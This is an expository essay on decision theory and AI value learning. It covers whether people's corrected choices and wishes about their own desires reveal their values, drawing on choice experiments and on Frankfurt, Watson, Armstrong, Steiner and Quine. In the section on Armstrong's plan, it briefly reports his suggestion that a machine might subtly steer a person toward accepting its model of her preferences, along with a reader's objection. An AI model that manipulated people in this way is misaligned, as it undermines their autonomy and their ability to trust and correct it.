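A listener can show someone her choice again and ask whether she would take it back, rather than why she made it. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this question in 1952, when the economist Maurice Allais gave him some choices between gambles at a conference in Paris. Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. On reflection he changed them, and he later wrote that he had corrected an error. He thought that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in the ordinary sense but can be wrong in a subtler one.

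Decision theorists have used this idea to define rationality and mistakes by the person's own judgment. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa calls a way of behaving rational for a person if she does not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) say that a person makes a mistake when she breaks a rule but would stop breaking it once she understood what the rule and her choices imply.

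When people call their own choices mistakes, they seem to provide evidence about their values that the choices alone lack. If the woman with the cake reads a record of a month of her evenings and says "That was a mistake," she is blaming her planner. If she shrugs, she is claiming the cake as something she values. To use either response as evidence, an observer has to assume that her second thoughts are closer to her values than her first. Nielsen and Rehbeck make this assumption openly, arguing that people who reconsider a choice know more about what it implies. The assumption is normative, because her policy includes both the choice and the revision, and an observer could treat the revision as the error.

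### Two rules for choosing gambles

Most experiments on this question use gambles, because decision theory has precise rules for choosing between them. One is transitivity. Someone who picks an even chance of $10 over a sure $4, and the sure $4 over a 20% chance of $18, should also pick the even chance of $10 over the 20% chance of $18.

Another is independence. If someone prefers gamble p to gamble q, she should still prefer p after mixing both with a third gamble, r, in the same proportions. In symbols, p ≻ q implies λp + (1 − λ)r ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r, where λ is the share of the original gamble in the mixture. Allais's problem shows how people break this rule. In this version, someone draws one of 100 tickets and makes two separate choices, each between a safe gamble and a risky one.

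| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the safe gamble in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Savage objected that in each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. He called this the sure-thing principle. Those eleven tickets offer the same options in both choices, so someone who prefers a certain million to ten chances in eleven of winning five million should play safe both times, and someone with the opposite preference should take the risk both times. Allais thought the common pattern was reasonable, because only in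 the first choice does the risky gamble mean giving up a certain fortune.

The choices fit two explanations. A person may have lost track of what the two gambles share, which is a fault in her planner, or her reward function may include how it would feel to throw away a guaranteed million.

### Arguing with people about their choices

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to settle the matter in 1974 by showing people arguments against their own choices. They gave 29 participants a problem like Allais's. Those who broke the principle then read Savage's case for it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When the participants chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

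Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people, who knew that one of their choices would determine what they earned. At first, 60 people broke the principle and 87 obeyed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 obeyed it, and after reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 broke it. Although 65 people changed sides, the number breaking the principle only rose from 60 to 61. Savage and Allais could each have said that the people who switched to his side had corrected an error.

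How well the two arguments worked varied from case to case. Half of the 32 people whom Savage's argument won over had originally broken the principle in the opposite way from Allais, taking the risk in the first choice and playing safe in the second. Nobody has offered a good reason for that pattern, and few people stuck to it. By the end, 50 of the 61 people who broke the principle did so in Allais's way.

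Mongin (2019) draws a different lesson from experiments that Allais's followers ran in the 1970s. He wants researchers to collect people's considered judgements as well as their choices, and to pay special attention to participants whose judgements show them to be rational. If some of these people endorse a rule, he argues, their endorsement gives it a kind of authority that ordinary choices cannot. This would make the test less dependent on people who are easily swayed. But researchers must already have some standard of rationality to select the rational participants.

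### Choosing the rules first

People may also give in to an argument because an expert presented it. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by asking people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any of their choices that broke those rules. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages, and any decision they made could determine their pay.

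In the first stage, participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles, which stood for unknown gambles. They could let the rule choose for them or keep the choice for themselves. For example, if someone adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C on her behalf. Apart from transitivity and independence, the researchers tested four rules:

- Dominance: if one gamble gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
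- Irrelevant alternatives: if someone picks a gamble from three options, she should still pick it from two when one of the others is no longer available.
- Branch independence: changing a part that two gambles share, such as tickets 12 to 100 in Allais's problem, should not change which one she picks.
- Consistency: someone who picks one gamble over another should always do so.

Each rule also had a reversed version, to catch people who would adopt any rule they saw. Reversed transitivity, for instance, meant choosing C over A. On average, about 85% of participants adopted each real rule, and about 10% adopted each reversed one.

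In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, most of them taken from earlier experiments in which people broke the rules. Participants who had adopted a rule were no better at following it than those who had not. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In the third stage, participants saw each rule they had adopted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Of the 468 conflicts, they resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by giving up the rule. They left 37% unresolved, and in the remaining 3% they made some other change. With the reversed rules, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 20% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 35%.

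Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices. The unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired. In a version where it cost $1 to keep control of a choice, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Others may have liked the rule in general but wanted an exception. In either case, a helper who knows that someone wants both to follow a rule and to keep a choice that breaks it still doesn't know which to respect.

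A follow-up experiment with 500 people online gives more reason for caution. It tested only independence. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and they did the same in 31% of conflicts with reversed independence, which nobody has much reason to value. Some of them were presumably accepting whatever the screen showed. One participant gave a different explanation, saying that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, so they used the rule to decide. Someone who does this is settling a question she had left open, and need not think her first answer was wrong.

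The online participants also took a test of reflective reasoning. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and gave up the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and gave up the rule in 30%. If we followed Mongin in giving more weight to a rational subgroup, and used this test to select it, we would have little reason to call these breaches mistakes.

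### A reason to break a rule

The diagrams in this experiment gave people no reason to break a rule. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suggest that one reason might be to avoid regret. In one of their examples, a single random draw decides what two gambles pay:

| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
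| Gamble B pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Gambles A and B each have a 20% chance of paying €30. A also has a 42% chance of paying €9 and a 38% chance of paying nothing, while B has a 38% chance of paying €9 and a 42% chance of paying nothing. A therefore dominates B and pays more on average, €9.78 compared with €9.42.

But because one draw decides both payments, whoever takes one gamble can see what the other would have paid. Someone who takes A has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had €30. With B, she can miss out on at most €21, if she gets €9 when she could have had €30.

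Suppose that regret grows with the square of the amount missed, so that missing €30 feels like losing €9, missing €21 like losing €4.41, and missing €9 like losing €0.81. With A, she has a 20% chance of missing €30 and an 18% chance of missing €9, so her average regret is 0.20 × 9 + 0.18 × 0.81 = €1.95. With B, she has a 20% chance of missing €21 and a 42% chance of missing €9, so her average regret is 0.20 × 4.41 + 0.42 × 0.81 = €1.22. Subtracting regret leaves A worth €7.83 to her and B worth €8.20, so she should take B. If regret grew only in proportion to the amount missed, A would still be better.

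In an earlier experiment that used the same gambles with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose B. An observer who assumes that people value only money would call that a mistake, but one who assumes they also want to avoid regret could call it a good decision. Economists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational, and people's choice of B cannot settle that question.

Regret can also lead people to break transitivity. Suppose the options are a sure €9, a gamble with a 70% chance of €14 and otherwise €3, and a gamble with a 40% chance of €24 and otherwise €5. Someone might take the sure €9 over the €14 gamble to avoid ending up with €3, and the €14 gamble over the €24 gamble to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. But she might also take the €24 gamble over the sure €9, because she would hate to miss €24. In another early experiment, 21 of 100 people chose in a circle like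 this.

### Changing the question and the sample

Herweg and colleagues repeated the three stages at the University of Bonn, testing dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They left out the reversed rules, which might have made the real ones look more attractive, and called the remaining rules "choice assistants". They also showed what both gambles would pay on the same draw. In the third stage, everyone could revise all their choices related to a rule at once, whether or not they had adopted or broken it. Participants were only reminded what they had chosen and what the assistant would have chosen, whereas those in the earlier experiment were told that their choices were inconsistent with the rule.

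An average of 61% of participants now adopted each rule. The researchers classified a breach as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and making choices that obeyed it. They classified it as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. With 237 people and four rules, there were 948 cases. In 59% of them, the person never broke the rule, and another 16% fitted neither category. Nearly 70% of the remaining quarter were intentional breaches.

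Much of the difference from the earlier result depends on whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted corrections only from people who had adopted the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including from 73% to 43% for transitivity. The display format affected the share much less. When a further 112 people saw the gambles in the plain format of the earlier experiment, the intentional share was still between 71% and 87% for every rule except dominance, which nobody broke.

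Both samples are defensible. Only someone who wants to follow a rule can fall short of it by her own standards, so it makes sense to study adopters. But leaving out everyone who rejects a rule will make breaches look more like mistakes. The classification used in Bonn tends to make them look more intentional. A participant who declined a rule, broke it and then changed nothing was counted as breaking it intentionally, and only participants who changed a choice could be counted as mistaken. Some of the "intentional" breaches may therefore have come from people who didn't bother to reconsider. However, participants had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes, so at least some of those who broke a rule intentionally had thought about it.

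A survey about retirement investments also found that people make an exception for regret. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to make imaginary investment choices, then showed them where their choices conflicted and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices better fitted all the rules tested except one related to regret. In a 2021 version, Benjamin and colleagues instead relate the exception to "a counterfactual reference point", which suggests a comparison with what might have happened. If the survey had tested only the other rules, the students' revisions would have looked like a simple return to standard theory.

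### Comparing real rules with reversed ones

The reversed rules can also be used to check whether people's corrections mean much. If people change their choices to fit an absurd rule as readily as a sensible one, they may just be complying. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the Ohio State data to test this. The original comparison had pooled all six rules and given more weight to people with many breaches. After they corrected the weighting and examined each rule separately, they found that people changed their choices more often for the real rule than for the reversed one in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

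They then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Participants who had adopted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their breaches, clearly more than the 7% for the reversed rule, but they left most breaches uncorrected. 78% of participants adopted the rule and 51% adopted its reverse, so many must have adopted both. These participants either had not understood the rules or were not paying attention.

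The results for the other four rules are less informative. When people broke consistency, they changed their choices in 79% of conflicts and never simply gave up the rule. But only 5% of the original participants had adopted reversed consistency, which left just seven conflicts for comparison. With so few cases, the lack of a reliable difference is weak evidence of how people regarded their breaches of consistency.

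Bayle and colleagues think that people who break the independence rule mostly reject it, which agrees with Humphrey and Kruse's result. They also suggest that some rules are so complicated that people can't tell they have broken them. The original experiment presented dominance, independence and branch independence as rules about mixtures of gambles, and participants left more conflicts with these three unresolved than with the other rules. Complicated rules create a problem for Gilboa's definition, under which a person who keeps her choice because she did not follow the explanation counts as rational, just like someone who understood it and disagreed.

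### Judgements that depend on the presentation

Armstrong and Mindermann objected to relying on people's own judgements of their rationality, because these judgements vary with a person's history and the framing of the question. The experiments largely support them. Whether people took back their choices depended on which argument they read, and the share of breaches that counted as mistakes depended on whether the researchers included people who had never wanted the rule. People do distinguish errors from values, but they can draw the distinction differently for the same choice.

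One reply is that the amount of variation depends on the rule:

| Rule | Adopted, Nielsen and Rehbeck | Conflicts in which people changed their choices, Nielsen and Rehbeck | Adopted, Herweg and colleagues | Clear breaches that were intentional, Herweg and colleagues | The same, adopters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 29% | 83% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 68% | 73% | 43% |
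| Consistency | 85% | 79% | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 40% | 91% | 63% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Dominance was the most popular rule in both experiments, and in Bonn it had the smallest share of clear breaches that were intentional. Among people who had adopted the rule, only 13% of clear breaches were intentional. An observer therefore has better grounds for calling a breach a mistake when the rule is dominance than when it is branch independence.

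Even dominance does not do well on every measure. At Ohio State, people changed their choices in only 29% of conflicts with it, the lowest figure for any rule. Whether people follow dominance also depends on how the gambles are displayed. In Bonn, 52% of participants broke it at least once when they could compare what the gambles paid on each draw, but none did when they saw only a list of prizes and probabilities. The list made it easy to see that one gamble was better, but hid the information that might have made them expect regret. Someone who thinks regret is a bias will prefer the list because it removes a distraction, while someone who thinks avoiding regret is a legitimate aim will object that the list leaves out something people care about.

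An observer could give more weight to corrections that people repeat when the choice is presented differently. If someone takes back a choice after reading the best arguments on both sides, and does so again with a different display, neither a one-sided argument nor a particular layout explains the reversal. The people who broke the sure-thing principle in the direction that nobody defends are a promising case, since many of them abandoned that pattern as soon as they saw an argument. Giving repeated corrections more weight makes the judgement more stable, but the observer still has to decide which presentations are fair and which arguments people should hear.

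Even if someone's choices followed the rules, they would not fully settle what she values. If she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, transitivity requires her to change at least one choice. Reversing any one of the three would remove the cycle, but each reversal would suggest different tastes. Someone who always picked the gamble she liked least could also satisfy transitivity and independence. Dominance is more informative about values because applying it assumes that people want more money, which is a safe assumption in an experiment that pays them.

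The woman who eats cake every evening breaks none of these rules, so her choices are consistent. If she calls them a mistake, she must be judging them by some other standard, such as a wish that she wanted cake less.

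## Preferences about preferences

A smoker lights a cigarette and says, "I wish I didn't want this." She is stating a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. She admits she wants the cigarette, and she doesn't have to regret anything to say this, because she may not have taken a puff yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives similar cases, such as a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions. People who choose rules for their own decisions, as in the experiments with gambles, also state meta-preferences, but the smoker's is about a particular desire.

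Someone who says "I love cake" could be describing a value or a weakness. If she says "I wish I didn't want cake", she seems to answer that question directly, because she is sorting her motives into those she accepts and those she doesn't.

### Three accounts from the 1970s

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the best-known account in 1971 as part of a theory of free will. Sider sets out its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves her to act, and a second-order volition is her wish that a particular desire be her will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a doctor might want to feel a craving for nicotine in order to understand her patients, but not want the craving to make her smoke.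 Frankfurt called anyone without second-order volitions a "wanton". A smoker who wants to be moved by her desire to quit is not a wanton, because she cares which desire she acts on, but when she smokes, her will is not the one she wants to have.

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey wrote about preferences among preferences in 1974. In his theory, people rank propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "She prefers smoking to abstaining" is itself a proposition, so a smoker can prefer that it be false of her. If S is smoking, A is abstaining, and ≻ means "is preferred to", she can have both S ≻ A and (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A). These don't contradict each other, because the first ranks actions and the second ranks preferences.

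In 1977, the economist Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole rankings of options. A diner could order the same ten dishes by taste, by their effect on her health, or by how the animals were treated, and then rank these three orderings by how much she would like to have each one. This conveys more than a wish about one desire. She might most like to have the ordering based on animal treatment, but prefer her present ordering, by taste, to the one based on health.

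### What the wish would show

Suppose that the woman with the cake feels a total pull of 5 towards eating it and 3 towards leaving it alone. She eats it. Here are three ways to divide the pull of 5 between her reward function and her planner:

| | Value of eating | Value of leaving it | Extra pull added by her planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values cake fully | 5 | 3 | 0 | Eats |
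| She values cake a little | 2 | 3 | 3 | Eats |
| She doesn't value cake at all | 0 | 3 | 5 | Eats |

Then she says, "I wish I didn't want this." An observer who assumes that people wish away only desires stronger than their values warrant can rule out the first row and attribute at least part of her desire to the planner. This sincerity assumption covers a new class of statements. It is normative like the others, because a woman in the first row could say the same thing out of misplaced guilt.

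The wish is consistent with either of the other two rows. Watson (1975) explains in *Free Agency* why both are possible. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees no value in doing so. In other cases, people value what they desire, but less than the strength of the desire suggests. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks that sex has some value but that a celibate life has more, so he gives up something he values. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, so he doesn't think he is losing anything of value by abstaining.

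A friend of the woman would act on this difference. On an ordinary evening, leaving the cake is better for her in both rows. At a birthday party, where leaving it might be worth only 1, she should have a slice if she values cake at 2 but not if she values it at 0.

Wishing not to have a desire doesn't always put that desire outside the reward function. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions a daydreamer who prefers not to prefer what can't happen. He objects because wanting hurts, and he may still think the thing he wants is wonderful. Likewise, a woman might wish she didn't want cake from a bakery that has closed for good. Watson notes that an unsatisfied desire can give someone a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower. The observer therefore has to know whether the woman objects to the cake or to wanting it.

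The woman could even object to the craving and still value the cake. Watson points out that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. If she values cake in this way, she would lose nothing by skipping it once the appetite had gone. She could wish to be rid of the appetite and still think the slices she has eaten were worth having.

### Why trust the higher desire?

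The rule that a disowned desire belongs to the planner favours the second-order desire over the first-order one. In his introduction to the anthology *Free Will*, Watson (1982) summarises his objection to Frankfurt from *Free Agency*, that higher-order desires are just further desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them too. Someone could be indifferent to which of her second-order desires prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton is indifferent to which of her first-order desires does. The woman may want cake, wish she didn't, and also wish she were less severe with herself, and the level of each desire gives no reason to favour it over the others.

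Frankfurt's reply is that the series stops when a person identifies with one of her desires. Once she commits herself decisively to it, he held, no question remains about what she wants at higher levels. Watson objects that Frankfurt meant to explain identification by higher-order desires, but a higher-order desire represents the person only if she already identifies with it. An observer faces a further difficulty, because the usual evidence that someone identifies with a desire is that she says so.

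Watson himself looks for a judgement about what is good instead of a desire about desires. Like Plato, he holds that thinking something worthwhile is itself a source of motivation, separate from appetite. On this view, "Cake isn't worth how I feel the next morning" has more authority than "I wish I didn't want cake," although it doesn't mention her desires. The two kinds of motivation differ in where they come from, and the object of a desire doesn't reveal that. A desire to eat can come from hunger, enjoyment or a wish to be well nourished. An observer who accepted this would ask the woman what she thinks is good about the cake, as well as what she wishes she wanted.

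But judgements of value can come from bad sources too. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the state conditions citizens to approve of the lives it has given them. Watson raises this case against Frankfurt and concedes in a footnote that it applies equally to his own theory.

The remaining reply is that a preference has authority if it survives reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's definition of "ideally considered preferences" as those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. This test would exclude the guilt that passes by lunchtime. It might not exclude the conditioned citizen's approval, which could survive any amount of thought. Applying the definition also requires knowing what counts as an error of reasoning. That is a question about the planner, which the observer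 wanted to use the woman's meta-preferences to answer.

Watson's reply is the most useful of the three because it changes what a listener should ask. None of the three shows that a listener should believe a statement merely because it is about desires.

### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

Armstrong has outlined a research agenda that gives meta-preferences influence but not automatic authority. He aims to build a single utility function, a numerical ranking of possible worlds, from everything one person prefers at about one time. He doubts that people already have such a function, so he expects to construct one rather than discover it.

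Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference exists inside a person's mental model of a situation and compares two possibilities that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the theorem about planners and rewards because it relies on what happens inside the brain. To work out which brain states represent "rich" or "cake", he would check which states predict which facts in the world, while guarding against contrived definitions that fit the facts by accident.

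In this plan, what people say stands in for the comparison in their heads when they are likely to be truthful. Questions can also prompt people to make comparisons they weren't already making. Because a long conversation could create preferences or push them to extremes, Armstrong allows only "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that disturb the person's usual state of mind as little as possible. He would give less weight to answers about very strange situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply.

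The system next groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to all situations and adds the groups up, weighted by their strength. It discards preferences that rest on false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they think it will make them happy and respected, the system keeps their wishes to be happy and respected, but steers the dater away from that person if the belief is wrong.

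Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. Suppose the woman's answers to short questions show that she prefers an evening with cake to one without, with a weight of 5, and sleeping well to sleeping badly, with a weight of 3. Cake keeps her awake, so she can't have both. She also has two meta-preferences. She wishes she wanted cake less, which on its own would cut its weight by 50%, and she doesn't want to be someone who restricts every pleasure, which on its own would raise it by 20%. Armstrong doesn't fix a formula, but he would combine the meta-preferences before applying them. If they simply add, the weight of cake falls by 30% to 3.5, which is still more than 3, so the synthesis favours cake. If her wish had been strong enough to cut the weight by 70%, the net reduction would have been 50%, leaving 2.5, and the synthesis would have favoured sleep.

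Where she has no relevant meta-preference, a default applies. She has never thought about whether she ought to enjoy serving cake to guests, so that preference keeps its original weight. The default for combining most preferences is a weighted sum, but Armstrong suggests a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score, for preferences about what kind of person to be, because he thinks these are more fragile. Suppose a large slice eaten alone scores 8 for being someone who enjoys life and 1 for being someone with self-control, while a small slice shared with a friend scores 4 on both. The large slice has the higher sum (9 against 8), but the small slice has the higher minimum (4 against 1). Armstrong admits that such choices of default are somewhat arbitrary. He compares them to starting the design of a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor. The person's own meta-preferences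 can then alter the rest.

To prevent circularity, each meta-preference may refer only to those below it. Without this restriction, "I want a simple moral system" could strengthen itself because it is a simple preference, and "I want complexity in my values" could weaken itself for the same reason. Armstrong leaves some self-referring preferences unsolved. The most awkward is the common habit of rejecting values because someone else has announced them. If a machine tells the woman "This is what you really prefer," she may well answer "No." He suggests involving her in the construction, and even raises the possibility of the machine subtly steering her towards accepting the result if it seemed safe. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the machine less. The suggestion also means that her verdict on the result, which is also something she says about her values, would not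 necessarily count.

Another reader pointed out that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would then give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That is sensible, but someone other than the person whose preferences they are has to decide when to do this.

### Is there such a thing as a meta-preference?

Armstrong tested the idea informally on himself by ranking the *Star Wars* films. He began with only a few firm comparisons, and he thinks he would have produced a substantially different ranking in another mood. Three things seemed to guide him beyond the films themselves. He wanted to avoid circular preferences, he favoured arguments he could defend in public, and he hoped to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was not a bad film. He was unsure whether all three were meta-preferences, because the second was largely subconscious and the third looked like an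 ordinary preference. He concluded that if it isn't clear what counts as a meta-preference, this part of his agenda needs improvement.

The woman's case has the same ambiguity. "I wish I wanted cake less" might express a preference about her desires, an ordinary preference for being slimmer, or a wish to sound disciplined. In Armstrong's system, only the first would change the weight given to her preference for cake. The second would be weighed against that preference, and the third might have nothing to do with cake.

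Charlie Steiner, another AI alignment researcher, makes two broader criticisms in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. One is that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers spent years designing features that people could understand, but the approach that eventually worked used larger models, more computing power and very little of that design. Steiner suspects the study of values will go the same way.

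His other criticism is that people often say things about how to weigh preferences that would be disastrous if anyone carried them out. Armstrong's short questions make this worse because each is answered separately, with no memory of the other answers and no model of the whole person to keep them consistent. In the comments on the post, Steiner adds that people sometimes give very poor answers about distant situations because they want to preserve their self-image. Wishes about one's own desires seem especially prone to this distortion, since "I wish I didn't want cake" makes the speaker look better than "I want cake."

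### Modelling people as they wish to be modelled

In *New year, new research agenda post*, Steiner finds a different use for meta-preferences. He imagines a computer with unlimited power generating a vast number of predictive models of the world, each of which includes a claim about what a certain person values. The computer scores these models using starting rules, such as how well they predict and how simple they are, together with examples that people have labelled as good. The best models will include some of the person's meta-preferences. The computer changes the scoring rules slightly to respect those preferences, then repeats the process.

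Steiner gives the example of a smoker. A model predicts his behaviour well by assuming that he wants cigarettes, but he would like anyone modelling him to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. After the update, models that do so score higher. In Armstrong's synthesis, a meta-preference changes how much a desire counts. In Steiner's approach, it changes whether the desire belongs to the reward function or the planner, which is closer to what the smoker asked for. Steiner thinks the same approach is necessary for recognising manipulation, because calling something manipulation means disowning some of the preferences it produced.

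He describes this as a sketch that still needs several miracles. Nobody knows how to extract higher-order preferences from the models or how to turn them into changes to the rules. Nobody has settled which judgements about bias the designers should put in at the start either, and the starting rules determine which higher-order preferences the computer finds.

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, takes the idea of revision further in what he calls "learning normativity". He wants a system in which people can correct feedback at any level, including their feedback about how to interpret feedback. He compares this to how children learn a language. They hear plenty of slips and unfinished sentences, yet they learn to treat some of what they hear as mistakes, even though nobody gave them a set of perfect sentences to start from. If the woman's wish about cake was a slip, she could withdraw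 it, and if her withdrawal was a slip, she could withdraw that. This is attractive because no single statement has to be perfectly reliable, but the system still has to act at any given moment on some view of which statements to believe.

### Statements about which statements to trust

*Normative assumptions* illustrates the problem with two statements, "I am not racist" and "I am telling the truth in the previous statement." Someone willing to mislead with the first could also mislead with the second, and a third statement confirming the second would itself need confirmation. This regress has the same form as Watson's objection, except that it concerns credibility rather than authority.

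An observer has to stop somewhere, and one way is to fix a level in advance, believing what people say about their desires and ignoring what they say about those remarks. A second is to apply every correction repeatedly until nothing changes, which is the natural end of Steiner's process. A third is to let a designer decide what counts. *Normative assumptions* proposes a version of this, in which researchers first choose the emotions and life stories they consider important, train a system to recognise them, and only then let it interpret people's answers. Armstrong grants that the system would still be learning from human answers, but he expects it to make less serious mistakes than one that draws its own categories.

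These rules can give different results for the same statements. Suppose the woman again gives cake a weight of 5 and sleep a weight of 3. She says "I wish I didn't want cake," firmly enough to cut cake's weight by 80%. Later she says "When I talk like that, it's mostly guilt," which reduces that cut by three quarters, from 80% to 20%. She says nothing further.

| Stopping rule | Weight of cake | Weight of sleep | What a friend should do |
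|---|---|---|---|
| Believe remarks about desires and ignore remarks about those remarks | 1 | 3 | Take the cake away |
| Apply every correction until nothing changes | 4 | 3 | Bring the cake |
| Let no wish cut a desire's weight by more than a quarter, as a designer might decide | 3.75 | 3 | Bring the cake |

Every rule uses the woman's own words, and none of them misquotes her. The friend's decision depends on which rule the friend adopts.

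Stopping at a fixed level is simple, and it fits Steiner's view that each extra step of this kind of reasoning makes a system less trustworthy. But it would disregard the woman's second remark, which may be her most perceptive. Repeated correction avoids favouring a level, but it doesn't always lead to one answer. Suppose she says every morning that her evening remarks come from craving, and every evening that her morning remarks come from guilt. An observer who starts by believing only the morning remarks has no reason to switch, and neither does one who starts with the evening remarks, so the answer depends on which set the observer believes first.

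Some remarks have no stable reading. If she says "Never believe what I say about my own honesty," an observer who believes her must disregard the remark, and then has no reason to disregard it. The contradiction disappears if the observer can partly believe her, since the level of trust then only has to equal one minus itself, which gives 50%. An observer who starts at full trust and moves a fifth of the way towards one minus the current level at each step would go from 100% to 80%, then 68%, and eventually settle near 50%. That figure comes only from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence of how honest she is.

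Letting a designer choose always produces an answer, and other people can inspect and criticise the choice. It is also the most paternalistic option, because the designer decides which of a person's wishes about herself count. Designers have some influence under the other rules too, since they choose which level to stop at or which point to start from.

Armstrong hopes that the choice won't matter much, because reasonable ways of combining a person's preferences should all avoid disaster even if they give different results. The cake example is compatible with that hope, since neither eating the cake nor going without it would be a disaster. But it shows that "adequate" outcomes can include opposite answers to the friend's question. A cautious friend could try several stopping rules, act where they agree, and ask the woman again where they don't. Her new answer would help only if the friend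 already knew what she meant by "want" and "guilt".

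## Whether interpreting speech brings the problem back

A listener who wonders whether to believe "I wish I didn't want cake" already assumes that they know what the words mean. An objector can question that assumption too. A listener can learn what a sentence means only from how people use it, which depends on what those people believe and want. But the listener hoped to use the sentence to learn what the speaker wants, so the reasoning seems circular.

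Suppose an observer sees the woman eat cake and hears her say "Cake is good," but doesn't know her language. The observer doesn't know whether her word "good" means good or bad, whether she thinks well or badly of cake, whether she speaks honestly, or whether her planner carries out her wishes or inverts them. Of the sixteen combinations, four fit what she says and does:

| Her word "good" means | What she thinks of cake | How she speaks | What her planner does |
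|---|---|---|---|
| Good | It is good | Honestly | Carries out her wishes |
| Bad | It is good | To mislead | Carries out her wishes |
| Good | It is bad | To mislead | Inverts them |
| Bad | It is bad | Honestly | Inverts them |

If the observer assumes that she is honest, she may still be a cake-lover who praises cake, or someone who dislikes cake, calls it bad in her own language and eats it anyway. To tell whether she likes cake, the observer also needs a dictionary. A dictionary alone isn't enough, because a woman who uses "good" to mean good may be lying. The objection gives the observer something else to assume, but it doesn't add to the values she might have, which already included liking and disliking cake. It succeeds if the observer can't get a dictionary without first assuming what she values.

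With real speakers, the strange readings require more assumptions. A review in The New York Review of Books of the philosopher Donald Davidson's essays gives the example of someone who says "the tides are dangerous here" beside a roaring riptide. A listener could take this to mean that the water is calm, but would then have to assume that the speaker has a death wish or hopes to lure the listener in. A listener who keeps adding such assumptions can preserve almost any reading.

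### Quine's translator

W. V. Quine, who taught Davidson, imagined a translator meeting a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai." The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit," then tests the guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes two arguments that Quine based on this case.

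Quine argued that a speaker's "yes" and "no" can't show what a single word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the same answers fit either reading of "gavagai." The translator could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as," and then a "yes" fits both readings. Quine concluded that no fact settles what the word refers to.

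This ambiguity makes little difference to what someone values, because the rival translations of "gavagai" are true on the same occasions. Likewise, the woman who asks for cake may mean a slice or the undetached parts of one, but a friend who goes to the bakery will bring home the same thing either way.

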